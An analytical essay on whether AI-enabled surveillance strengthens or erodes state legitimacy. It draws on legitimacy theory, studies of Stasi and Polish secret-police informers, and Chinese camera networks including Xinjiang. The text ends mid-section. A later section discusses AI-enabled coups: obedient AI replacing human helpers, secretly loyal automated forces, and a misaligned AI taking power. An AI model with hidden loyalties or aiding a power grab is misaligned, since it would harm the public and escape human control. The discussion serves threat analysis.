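# How AI-enabled surveillance could strengthen or undermine the legitimacy of state power

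## What legitimacy is and how surveillance can affect it

State surveillance is a government's systematic collection and use of information about people to enforce laws, run public services or keep opponents in check. Governments have long done this with registers and paid informers. More recently, they have used artificial intelligence (AI), software that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions, for much of this work. It matches faces, reads number plates, links records and flags people for officials to look at.

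Legitimacy can be perceived or normative. A state has perceived legitimacy when the people it governs believe that it has a right to rule and that they should obey it. It has normative legitimacy when it actually has that right. Either can exist without the other. Millions of people may think a fairly elected government stole the vote, and a dictator may win sincere devotion through propaganda.

### Belief, right and consent

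The best-known account of perceived legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that calling a regime legitimate means that the people living under it have a certain faith in it. They may have that faith because the order has lasted a long time, they are devoted to a particular leader, or they trust that the rulers act under law. Weber was interested in this faith because he thought it produced steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit.

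Philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" in its normative sense. John Rawls took the main problem to be how a state could justify using force on its own citizens, and he thought an institution could be legitimate and still be unjust. Joseph Raz distinguished an authority that people merely obey from one that has the right to command them. Bernard Williams's argument bears most directly on surveillance. He argued that a state has to supply security and the conditions for cooperation, and also has to justify how it supplies them. A government that cuts crime by filming everybody would still have to justify the filming.

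In *The Legitimation of Power*, the British political theorist David Beetham (1991) argued that Weber had badly misled social scientists by treating legitimacy as only a matter of belief. On that view, Beetham observed, a government could manufacture its own legitimacy, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe must have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. He proposed three tests that an observer can apply using public evidence. They ask whether rulers acquire and use their power according to the rules, whether the rules fit beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and whether the ruled have done something that counts in their society as consenting, such as voting or swearing an oath. He called a breach of the rules illegitimacy, a mismatch between rules and beliefs a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent delegitimation, all of which come in degrees.

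Beetham's tests apply fairly easily to surveillance. A police force that scans faces without any legal power to do so fails on legality. If it has that power but uses it in ways most people would find indefensible, it has a legitimacy deficit. Beetham held that a deficit can exist before anyone complains: he thought British elections were losing legitimacy as the results drifted away from vote shares, well before the public took up the issue. A secret surveillance programme could therefore create a deficit before the public learns of it. When people refuse to register, or march against the cameras, they withdraw consent. Since Beetham measures a regime against the beliefs of its own society, a state could pass all three tests and still lack normative legitimacy by a philosopher's standard.

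People also accept a state for different reasons. Performance legitimacy is acceptance based on results, such as safety or growth, while procedural legitimacy is acceptance based on fair and lawful decision-making and enforcement. The American psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that procedure matters more than police forces tend to assume. As *Procedural Justice in Policing* recounts, he was arguing against deterrence theory, the view that fear of punishment controls crime. Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, compare two explanations of why the public accepts the police. The instrumental explanation is that police earn acceptance by making the threat of punishment credible, keeping crime down and spreading their services evenly. Tyler's explanation is that they earn it by making decisions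 and using their authority fairly.

If Tyler is right, a camera network that catches more offenders may win less acceptance than the police expect. Tyler et al. (2015) say that heavy public spending on surveillance and sanctions has had mixed effects. But the theory is about procedures that people "will experience as being fair", as Tyler put it in a UVA Law podcast interview, and its prediction is less clear for someone who walks past a camera and never learns that it scanned their face.

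### Capable, stable and unaccepted

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, for example by collecting taxes or finding suspects. Regime stability is how likely the current rulers and rules of government are to last. A regime can have a lot of both but little perceived legitimacy.

In the autumn of 1989, Czechoslovakia's government ran the economy, conscripted young men and kept its critics out of public life. It looked permanent, even to those critics. When Jan Urban, an activist in the dissident group Charter 77, proposed that the group contest the elections due in June 1991, his friends laughed at him. A week later thousands of students filled Wenceslas Square in Prague, a general strike followed, and the regime collapsed.

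The economist Timur Kuran (1989) modeled how this can happen by distinguishing the political preferences people hold privately from those they profess in public. A regime that most people hate may have wide public support because nobody wants to be the first to oppose it. A minor shock can then lead some people to oppose it openly and others to join them. *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that before the revolutions of 1989, East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The model explains well why the revolutions were a surprise, but it is less useful for predicting revolutions, because it implies that a quiet country with a hated government looks much like one with an accepted government.

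Beetham concluded from the same events that a regime without legitimacy has only coercion to fall back on, so it can collapse very quickly once people doubt that the coercion will come, as they did when Mikhail Gorbachev ruled out Soviet intervention. He also observed that such a regime can stop people from doing what they want and still be unable to get them to do what it wants. Poland's president, Wojciech Jaruzelski, said in May 1990 that the communist party had repeatedly tried economic reform and always met public resistance, whereas a government with public confidence could ask for sacrifices. Surveillance plainly helps a state to stop people, but it is much less clear whether it helps to win their cooperation.

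Trust, obedience and silence are different things, and none of them measures legitimacy. Trust is an expectation that an institution will behave well, and a person may trust the police to answer an emergency call while denying that the government has any right to rule. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, warns that writers often use "trust", "attitude" and "acceptance" interchangeably although the terms refer to different things. Obedience is conduct, which fear or habit can produce as well as conviction. The National Institute of Justice's *Legitimacy and Community Cooperation With Law Enforcement*, an American talk on the procedural model, distinguishes deferring to an officer from keeping the law in daily life and from helping the police to fight crime. Fear would explain the deference far more easily than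 the help. Silence is the weakest evidence because it fits contentment, indifference and terror equally well, and people under heavy surveillance may keep quiet or lie to a pollster whatever they think. Beetham preferred to look at public acts and thought it a mistake to ask people whether they believe in a regime's legitimacy. *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, from the development research service GSDRC, interprets his account as requiring both perceptions and actions, which is safer because each can mislead.

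### How surveillance can raise or lower legitimacy

Surveillance could increase a state's performance legitimacy by reducing crime. For this to happen, monitoring must help the police catch or deter offenders, people must notice that they are safer, and they must credit the state for it, but each of these steps can fail separately.

Enforcement might also become fairer, because a well-made system could treat similar cases alike, whereas an officer with discretion can single out whomever he likes. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) give the example of the US tax authority's automated system, which audits claimants of a credit for low earners at a high rate, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to process. These audits disproportionately affect Black single mothers. They suggest that better software could take context into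 account and also handle the complicated returns of the rich.

Governments also need information, because they can regulate only what they can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when officials can learn about it from records such as birth registers and land records. Bullock and colleagues mention that electronic payments made the economy more legible in countries like India and helped suppress black markets. A government that knows who is poor or ill is at least able to help them.

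The harm can begin with a false positive, an innocent or unrelated person whom a system flags. The proportion of flagged people who are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the system looks for. When the trait is rare, even a fairly accurate system can raise mostly false alarms. Someone who loses a benefit or spends a night in a cell because of a false alarm has a grievance about procedure, and so do the relatives and neighbours who hear of it.

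Function creep is the use of a surveillance system for purposes other than the one that justified it. In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, the philosopher Peter Königs (2022) gives the example of American immigration officers who ran facial recognition on millions of driver's licence photographs without asking states or courts for approval. He points out that the drivers had not approved it either. Any public consent to collecting the photographs hardly extends to this use.

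A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they may be watched. It can occur even if the surveillance is never misused. Königs notes that the risk of later misuse restricts people's freedom now, because they adjust their behaviour in anticipation.

Surveillance may also change what rulers need from the people they rule. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that factory employment strengthened ordinary people against elites by making mass mobilisation more likely and harder to suppress, and that democracies of the early twentieth century responded with social security and collective bargaining. Beetham similarly argues that employers came to terms with organised workers once they needed good-quality work and could no longer treat workers as replaceable. He adds that public feeling can affect armies too. In Iran in 1979, the Shah's troops lost their loyalty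 in the face of repeated mass protests. A government that can find organisers early, using machines instead of human watchers who might refuse, has less reason to strike such bargains. It could then become more stable while losing normative legitimacy. This remains a conjecture about incentives, but it is the most worrying possibility because the usual warning signs would be missing.

### What AI changes

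All of this could happen with paper files, but AI makes it cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of maintaining surveillance at scale. Officers used to review camera footage after someone reported a crime, if they had time, whereas a model can analyse every feed continuously. AI can also identify people at a distance. An officer who wants to check someone's papers has to stop them, so they know about the check, but a camera system can get a name from a face or number plate without any encounter.

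AI-enabled surveillance also links records that separate offices collected for tax, health or transport into a single file on each person. Sania and colleagues list the use of administrative data for law enforcement among the main features that make a system useful for repression. Prediction goes further, because officials can act on a person's score before the person has done anything. Sania and colleagues warn that loose thresholds of suspicion have in practice covered protesters and entire ethnic or religious minorities.

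They compared six systems, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and followed each from the first idea to oversight. They found the same dangerous features in democracies and autocracies, in varying mixtures, although they had expected strong differences between kinds of regime. These features included what they call symbolic safeguards, meaning accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces. A democratic constitution therefore does not by itself keep such features out. The comparison cannot establish how common the features are, because the researchers chose systems that already fitted a framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism and worked from public documents in English.

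Cheap monitoring also changes what it is like to live under a given law. Bullock and colleagues call the extreme case "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes even minor infractions that it used to overlook. Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of a driving-software update that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. This is illegal, but the police seldom enforce the rule, which Bullock and colleagues think exists largely to give officers discretion in odd cases. Once software was driving, the regulator could see every rolling stop and insisted on full compliance, which would seem draconian if imposed on people. The authors allow that automated enforcement may do some good by exposing bad laws that survived only because nobody applied them strictly.

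### When a democracy watches everyone

Königs also locates the real objection to mass surveillance by a democracy in total enforcement. Critics usually complain about privacy, but Königs thinks this conflates the worries that the state collects people's data, that somebody may look at it, and that the state may misuse it. To isolate the worry about collection, he imagines a perfectly benign state whose safeguards stop any official or hacker from accessing the data illicitly, and which only ever uses the data to enforce laws justly. He finds nothing to object to in such a state. He admits that it still makes him uneasy, which he attributes to our having known only real surveillance systems.

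People in the benign state have lost control of their information, which is a loss of privacy on one common definition. Königs replies that this loss matters only because of what may follow from it. He discusses an example from the philosopher Kevin Macnish, in which a woman leaves her diary in a coffee shop and gets it back half an hour later from a stranger who never opened it. She lost control of the diary, but it is hard to say how this harmed her. Königs thinks it would have been a harm in itself if the stranger had read the diary, though he concedes that he has little more than intuition to support this.

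Modern systems involve relatively little human reading of the data, so Königs's case rests mainly on how the state uses it. States use surveillance to enforce laws, and enforcement can end in prison. If a state has no right to enforce a law, it is wrong to watch people in order to enforce it. Königs sees three ways an established democracy could lack that right. It may decay and leave its cameras and files to worse rulers. It may attach inhumane punishments to its laws; no vote could legitimise boiling people in oil, and Königs would say something similar about prison for non-violent crimes. Or its procedures may already be too poor to confer legitimacy. Actual democracies fall well short of Rawls's standard, that officials act on reasons other citizens could reasonably accept, and of Philip Pettit's, that citizens have an equal share in popular control of government.

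The argument from decay seems the soundest of these, because it needs no unusual moral premise, only the observation that equipment and archives outlast governments. The argument about prison rests on a view of punishment that Königs himself calls somewhat contrarian. The argument about defective procedures is too broad, because it would count against police officers and tax inspectors as well as cameras. Königs accepts that surveillance is only the tool here, but replies that it lets states enforce laws far more thoroughly than they once could. This reply is fair, because a doubtful law does more damage if the state applies it every time, although patchy enforcement also harms people, and officers choose which people it harms.

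Königs's scheme leaves out error. He stipulates that the benign state enforces its laws justly, so it never arrests the wrong person, but an official who acts in good faith on a false match still does real harm. Königs also gives too little weight to chilling effects, which he mentions in a footnote. If people stop criticising and organising because they fear what the state has on file about them, surveillance damages the procedures that were supposed to make the laws legitimate, and the state can no longer treat the absence of protest as a sign of consent. This can happen even when the state is not malign if citizens cannot check the safeguards, and in real states they mostly cannot. Königs could accept much of this, since he says that mass collection is a reason for concern in normal circumstances.

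He agrees with Macnish that processing by software without "semantic understanding" differs significantly from access by a human being. That assumption is weaker now that language models can summarise a person's messages and answer an official's questions about them. Whether or not the model understands anything, the official learns roughly what a human reader would have learned.

Königs's objections to surveillance are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count against it but are not necessarily decisive. He does not conclude that democracies should stop surveillance, because something weightier, such as preventing a catastrophic terrorist attack, could override his objections in a given case.

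### Despotism or incapacity

Bullock and colleagues ask where the balance between state and society might settle if AI becomes much more capable. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Their framework comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where a strong state and a strong society keep each other in check. The corridor runs between the despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates society, and the absent Leviathan, a state that cannot keep order or provide services. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places China and Iran on the despotic side, the Democratic Republic of the Congo on the absent side, and Britain and the United States inside the corridor. These placements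 match those in Acemoglu and Robinson's book, but this is weak confirmation if the language models were trained on the book.

AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. If the state uses it better than private groups do, officials can follow individuals and predict trends in real time, and automated agencies can concentrate decisions among very few people. If private groups adopt it faster, they can build financial structures, communication channels and false identities that officials cannot penetrate, while billions of software agents generate more activity than any regulator can follow. The authors call this competition a "legibility arms race". A state that loses it might keep its laws and elections but govern less and less.

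The argument includes no measurements and depends on who adopts the technology first, which nobody knows. It also tends to treat legitimacy and capacity as rising and falling together, though Czechoslovakia shows that they don't always. A country could also move in both directions at once. Hiding from surveillance takes money and skill, so a state might see nearly everything that ordinary people do and very little of what rich firms or competent criminals do. It would be despotic towards most of its citizens and absent where they most needed it, and it would do badly on both procedure and performance.

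The proposed remedies include technology that lets agencies use data without seeing all of it, human officials with real authority over automated decisions, and democratic oversight of the systems. Governments would have to adopt most of these themselves. Beetham's account gives them a motive to do so, because he holds that rulers keep their legitimacy mainly by respecting the limits on their power. But that motive depends on how much they need people's willing cooperation, and cheap surveillance may reduce that need.

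## Secret police informers in East Germany and Poland

Before cameras and databases, a state that wanted to watch everyone had to use people, and East Germany did this more extensively than almost any other country. In the 1980s its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Together they made up roughly one in 75 East Germans. Most of the records survived the regime, so economists can compare places that had many informers with places that had few.

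### How the Stasi worked

The East German government had good reason to fear its citizens. Strikes and demonstrations broke out across the country in June 1953, and about 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. The Stasi grew quickly after the 1953 uprising. It came to rely more on covert methods than on open persecution, and in its directives it called informers the "main weapon against the enemy".

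Informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and met Stasi officers in secret to report on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi picked its informers and generally turned volunteers away. It very rarely forced anyone to inform. Some of those it approached agreed out of conviction, and others for advantages such as help at work.

Officers used the reports to decide people's futures. A student they suspected of disloyalty could lose a university place, and a worker could lose a promotion or a job. Relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too, and some reports led to arrests. The Stasi also spread distorted stories that contained enough truth to be believable, which ruined friendships and careers. People knew about this. One East German compared the Stasi's presence to a scratchy T-shirt. The historian Gary Bruce found that the great majority of citizens had direct contact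 with the Stasi several times in their lives.

The Stasi was oddly decentralised for such a centralised state. East Germany's 15 districts could not make laws and carried out Berlin's decisions, but each district's Stasi office chose how to secure its territory and directed the county offices below it. Practice therefore varied a lot between districts. Karl-Marx-Stadt had 11 per cent of the population but about a third of the people under constant observation. Magdeburg had 8 per cent of the population but 17 per cent of the two million telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped.

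In late 1989 Stasi officers began destroying their files, but protesters occupied the Stasi's offices and saved most of the files. A public agency has been piecing together the shredded ones ever since. Since 1992 anyone has been able to ask to read their own file.

### Why the information did not save the regime

Opposition grew through the 1980s, when the informer network was at full strength, and the Wall fell on 9 November 1989. This is partly because informers are good at finding opposition groups that hold meetings. The Stasi could deal with a group of a dozen people by placing an informer in it, starting a rumour or blocking somebody's career. It had no such method for the roughly 70,000 people who marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Most of them had never organised anything, so informers had little to report about them beforehand.

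Preference falsification, as Kuran described it, was a deeper problem for the secret police. Informers can only report what people say, and people may not know themselves whether they would join a protest once others had. People also say less when they suspect that someone present is an informer, so a secret police that everyone knows about loses some of the information it could have collected.

Dispersing a crowd also takes more than knowing about it. The authorities had armed forces ready in Leipzig that evening and did not use them. Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power at the Forethought institute, describes a theory that helps explain this in *46*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). It comes from *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Singh argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning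 side, so each of them acts on what he expects the others to do. This fits Beetham's point about regimes that rest on coercion. Once people stopped expecting the forces to obey, the Stasi's files could not restore that expectation. The files may still have kept the regime in power for some extra years, since we cannot know how long it would have lasted with a smaller Stasi.

### What the informers cost East Germany

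*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) concludes that denser spying left people with less trust in each other and in institutions long after the Stasi had gone. The 2019 version of the study describes the method and estimates in detail.

Operative informers, who did the actual spying, made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county during the 1980s, with a range of 0.12 to 1.03 per cent. A direct comparison of all the counties shows slightly more trust where there were more informers, but this is misleading because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places that were already different.

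Lichter and colleagues therefore compared pairs of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which should have been much alike except that they answered to different Stasi district offices. They checked this with data from the 1920s and 1930s and found no link within the pairs between informer density in the 1980s and earlier differences in voter turnout, religion, unemployment or self-employment.

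A county office might still have recruited more informers for some local reason that also affected trust. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and should affect the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument for each county was the average informer density in the *other* counties of its district, which reflects how keen the district office was on informers but leaves out the county's own peculiarities. They then used only the part of each county's informer density that this average predicted.

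The outcome data come from a large household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. The researchers assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved. They measured effects per standard deviation of informer density, a measure of spread equal to about 0.14 percentage points here, or a bit more than a third of the average density.

| Outcome | What the survey measured | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
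|---|---|---|
| Trust between people | Trust in strangers, 2003 and 2008 | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperation | Reciprocal behaviour, 2005 and 2010 | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Voting | Intention to vote, 2005 and 2009 | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Political interest | Average over 1990–2010 | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | Average over 1990–2010 | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
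| Unemployment | Share of time out of work | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Self-employment | Chance of ever becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Income | Monthly earnings of people in work | 84 euros lower |

The effect on trust in strangers is real but small. The political effects are larger and matter more for legitimacy, although the term "institutional trust" overstates what was measured. The table covers voting, political interest and engagement, but not whether people trusted the government or thought it had a right to rule. People stay away from elections for many reasons, and these elections took place in a new democratic state that had never employed the Stasi. If spying by one government made people withdraw from politics under the next, the damage outlived the regime that caused it, which is worse than if that regime had only lost support.

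The timing supports this reading. People in heavily spied-on counties were already less interested in politics right after reunification, and turnout there was lower in the two national elections of 1990. People could not read their files until 1992, so the damage probably came from living with informers rather than from learning later who they were. Differences in unemployment and income between more and less heavily watched counties appeared only from the mid-1990s. By then, each standard deviation increase in surveillance was also associated with about 0.28 fewer years of education. The effects were smaller among people born from 1974 on, who had spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi.

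The findings on population are much less reliable. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), a first draft, reported that counties with more informers lost more people through the 1990s and 2000s, using a different method from the one used for trust. A second draft, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016), also reported that more people left these counties. By 2019 the same researchers were following individuals, and they found that surveillance had no significant effect on whether someone left their old county. The claim that Stasi spying caused more people to leave the counties with the most informers should probably be dropped.

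They also estimated that the Stasi could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. They calculated this by multiplying the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in informer density by 2.84, the average number of standard deviations by which density would have to fall to reach zero. But the typical pair of neighbouring counties differed by only about one standard deviation. Every county in the study had some informers, and every resident knew about the Stasi, so the data provide little evidence about a country with no informers.

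The study has other weaknesses. Its results depend heavily on the design. For three of the eight outcomes, the simple correlation and the comparison of neighbours have opposite signs. The researchers take this as proof that simple correlations mislead, and they may well be right, but the reader must then trust their design. Informer density also changed less across district borders than one might hope. Neighbouring counties in different districts differed by 0.149 percentage points on average, compared with 0.121 for neighbours in the same district. Excluding East Berlin left only 14 districts, and when the researchers adjusted for this small number, the effect on self-employment was no longer quite significant.

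Differences in local officials' zeal are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Historians think informer density varied partly because some district leaders were more diligent or loyal than others. A district with a zealous Stasi may also have had zealous party officials, school heads and factory managers, and the instrument cannot separate their effects because they would all vary by district. The researchers reply that districts only carried out central orders, and their results hardly change when they control for political arrests or for party membership among the local elite. These points address much of the concern, but they don't account for how harshly a head teacher, for example, treated a pastor's daughter.

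### Protest and sabotage in Poland

In communist Poland, surveillance seems to have made protest more common while the regime lasted, not rarer as we would expect if informers made people withdraw from politics. Two political scientists studied Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, where declassified records list how many secret police officers worked in each of 297 municipalities from 1945 to 1989. Only 49 municipalities ever had an officer. The officers recruited and ran the informers, so their number is a reasonable proxy for the size of the whole local network.

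The researchers measured protest by counting strikes by the independent trade union Solidarność, and found 276 between 1980 and 1986. They measured sabotage using unpaid Saturday work, such as cleaning streets, which the government called voluntary but made people do. Many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of the work done in each municipality from 1975 to 1979, and the researchers treated a low value per head as sabotage.

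Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. The protest figure rose to 0.16 when each municipality was compared only with itself over time, after adjusting for events that affected the whole region in a given year. The same analysis was not possible for sabotage because only two municipalities had enough data.

Secret police go where they expect trouble, so the researchers also needed a factor that brought officers to a town for reasons unrelated to protest. They used the presence of Catholic priests who spied for the secret police. In the late 1940s and 1950s the police pressured priests into spying, often with compromising information, and these priests helped to recruit others, partly by using what they heard in confession. In one part of the region the number of informants rose from two to fourteen in two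 months of 1952. The Church assigned priests mostly to fill vacancies and had no wish to help the police, so chance determined which towns got priests who could be pressured. Towns with compromised priests did not differ from others in the Prussian census of 1871 or in their record of resistance before 1949. Using these priests as the instrument gave the same result, with surveillance leading to more protest and less sabotage.

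The researchers propose two reasons for the protest. The first is anger. They interviewed 20 people and analysed 62 testimonies by dissidents, and fury was the emotion most strongly associated with surveillance. The second is that when anyone might be an informer, honest opponents need a way to prove that they aren't. Surveillance that was supposed to keep people apart therefore gave some of them a reason to take a public stand. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of working for the police and let him in only after he had taken part in a public hunger strike.

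They attribute the fall in sabotage to discipline within the opposition. Slacking and drunkenness would have let the government portray strikers as a rabble and send in the police, so Solidarność leaders kept members in line and even made sure they turned up for Saturday work.

The dates are a problem for this last explanation, because the sabotage figures stop in 1979 and Solidarność was founded in 1980. Earlier opposition groups may have kept the same discipline, but they were much smaller. Fear seems a simpler explanation for why people worked harder on Saturdays in towns with more secret police. The researchers doubt it, partly because their witnesses seldom mentioned fear. But those witnesses were mostly dissidents, and people whom the police had frightened into silence would not have left such testimony. The protest result is stronger, although a compromised priest might have affected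 a town in other ways, for instance by turning parishioners against authority in general. Such an effect would have had to last thirty years, however.

The Polish and German results can both be true. Suspicion may discourage most people from politics while pushing the most committed to act openly. Whether others then join them depends on whether an organisation exists to mobilise support. Poland had Solidarność, while East Germany had nothing comparable until the autumn of 1989. Neither study measured whether people thought the government had a right to rule. The Polish study does show that surveillance can increase both attendance at compulsory work and strikes in the same population, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as acceptance.

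### Cameras are not neighbours

These findings don't all apply directly to AI, because much of the harm came from informers being people's friends and colleagues. Anyone who learned that a friend or colleague had informed for the Stasi had a reason to trust friends and colleagues less, and a camera on a lamp post doesn't give them that reason. Lichter and colleagues accept that electronic surveillance probably makes their finding on trust between people less relevant, but they expect that trust in institutions could still suffer. They point out that many people said they had changed how they used their phones after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence was intercepting communications on a mass scale.

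The Polish mechanisms should weaken too. When cameras replace informers, dissidents no longer have to go on hunger strike to prove that they are not informing. The two political scientists think that surveillance provokes protest only if it is fairly open, covers most of life and never stops. They also suggested, as speculation, that digital surveillance provokes less resistance because it is hidden and people can escape it by staying offline. Their point about hiddenness is a good one, because Polish dissidents were furious at agents they had actually caught, and people rarely find out that an algorithm is tracking them. Staying offline, however, does not protect people from software that recognises faces in the street.

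A government that replaces informers with machines might collect the same amount of information while losing less trust and provoking less anger, which would make AI surveillance safer for rulers than the Stasi was. But machines may replace informers only partly. China still relies heavily on informers alongside its camera networks, according to accounts that Lichter and colleagues cite. Machines can also interfere with friendships. If software can read every message on a phone, people have to be careful what they write even to a friend they trust completely.

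### Rulers who need fewer people

The Stasi relied on 227,000 people who were willing to help it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that such dependence has always limited rulers and that AI could end it. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. All of them can refuse, which spreads some power through society regardless of the constitution. If AI systems could do these jobs and answered to a single person, that person would no longer need anyone else's agreement. The argument goes beyond better cameras to systems that outperform the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking.

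Loyal AI systems inside a government could watch people, censor them and identify political opponents without any official agreeing to it. Davidson told Filan that the people who carry out government policy today have some ethical standards and don't want to support really awful surveillance, whereas AI systems would follow the head of state's instructions with far fewer qualms. He added that leaders who are grabbing power currently need ideologies and justifications that their supporters can rally behind. Although he does not use the word, this is a claim about legitimacy, because rulers now have to persuade at least their own helpers that they are in the right, and a ruler with automated helpers could stop doing so.

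Second, strikes would lose their force. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one, because people throughout society were so unhappy with its rule and the country could not function without them. Strikers in Poland had the same kind of power, because the government still needed steel however closely it watched the steelworkers. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a ruler who could replace the strikers with machines could ignore them. Even the people who had helped the ruler take power would become replaceable.

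One reader of the paper's online summary proposed training AI systems to have some sense of their proper purpose, so that they would refuse to help with a coup, and never building a version that obeys every order. A reply called this plausible and suggested that companies could still make models that were very useful for their own work. If this worked, software would provide the refusals that used to come from clerks and soldiers. A supplier can also refuse to take part, as Anthropic did in its 2026 contract dispute with the American government. But both protections depend on who trains the system, and a government that trains its own models can leave the refusals out.

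A ruler who replaces his human helpers with machines also has to trust the machines. In the same *AI-Enabled Coups* discussion, someone pointed out in a reply that a person attempting a coup could not easily use people to control the AI, since most people would oppose the plan, so a misaligned AI, one with aims of its own, could easily take power. Another commenter worried that hackers might impersonate the person in charge or secretly alter the AI's training. Both dangers are real for the ruler, but they should not reassure the public much, because a ruler may overlook or accept them, and the public would be no better off under a hacker.

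These replies are all consistent with the claim that rulers currently need people. But the East German record casts doubt on how much that need restrains rulers, at least in surveillance. The Stasi found informers so easily that it could turn volunteers away, and it almost never had to force anyone to inform. If nearly one in a hundred citizens will inform on friends for a government that has had to wall its people in, the watchers' consciences are a weak safeguard. Machines would save such a government money and keep its secrets better, but they would replace people who mostly did what it asked.

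The armed forces held back in Leipzig, and replacing informers with cameras would not have changed that. The most important step in the argument is therefore from software that watches to machines that can use force. Davidson agrees that automated armed forces are the extreme case. He told Filan that a plotter might need only about 10 per cent of them to be secretly loyal, provided that the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Inaction saved the marchers in Leipzig because the government needed its forces to act, but in a coup it would help the plotter.

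## Facial recognition cameras in China

China has supplemented human surveillance with machines on a larger scale than any other country. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of cameras in its public places at about 200 million by 2018. Unlike the Stasi, which hid its informers, the Chinese authorities put up signs telling people that they are on camera. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) describes rural cameras with loudspeakers that broadcast reminders and corrections to residents.

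### Skynet, Sharp Eyes and their buyers

The cameras grew out of the Golden Shield Project, a police computing programme that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase, described in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), gave local police population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and terminals that scanned identity cards in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The police also kept a list of residents they thought might threaten stability. If someone on the list booked a train to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

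The second phase added street cameras. Skynet is the best-known camera programme in the cities, and Sharp Eyes, named after a Mao-era slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses, extended the cameras to the countryside. Local governments and police forces buy most of the equipment and publish many of their purchase notices. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* describes one notice from Shishan, a town in Guangdong province that wanted to cover 30 per cent of its key public spaces. By the town's own formula, this required about 9,900 cameras, and full coverage would have required more than 33,000. By comparison, the whole city of Chicago, which is known for its cameras, had 30,000 government-run ones in 2018.

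With facial recognition software, police can use this footage to identify people in a crowd or follow one person across a city. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has used these tools most harshly in Xinjiang, a north-western region home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, most of them Muslim. In 2014, after a series of deadly attacks, it announced a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. The police there fed data from cameras, checkpoints and phone searches into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it directed officers' attention to people who used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided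 using their own front door or rarely socialised with neighbours.

In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to internal Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Locking up two-thirds of the people a system flags, within days, amounts to treating a flag as proof of guilt. Because very few people are terrorists and the criteria were as loose as electricity use, nearly all of those flagged must have been false positives.

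The campaign in Xinjiang fails each of Beetham's tests. The regional government amended its rules to provide for the camps only in October 2018, more than a year after they began operating. The rules treated ordinary religious practice as a danger, so they could hardly rest on beliefs that Uyghurs shared with their rulers. Uyghurs had no way to give or withhold consent, because refusing to cooperate was a reason for suspicion. The Chinese government called the camps vocational training centres and credits the campaign with ending the attacks. Even if that is true, it is a claim about performance, and the people harmed by the campaign had no say in it.

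### Does facial recognition prevent unrest?

The question is more open elsewhere in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most careful attempt to answer it, examines whether unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition and whether there is less unrest afterwards.

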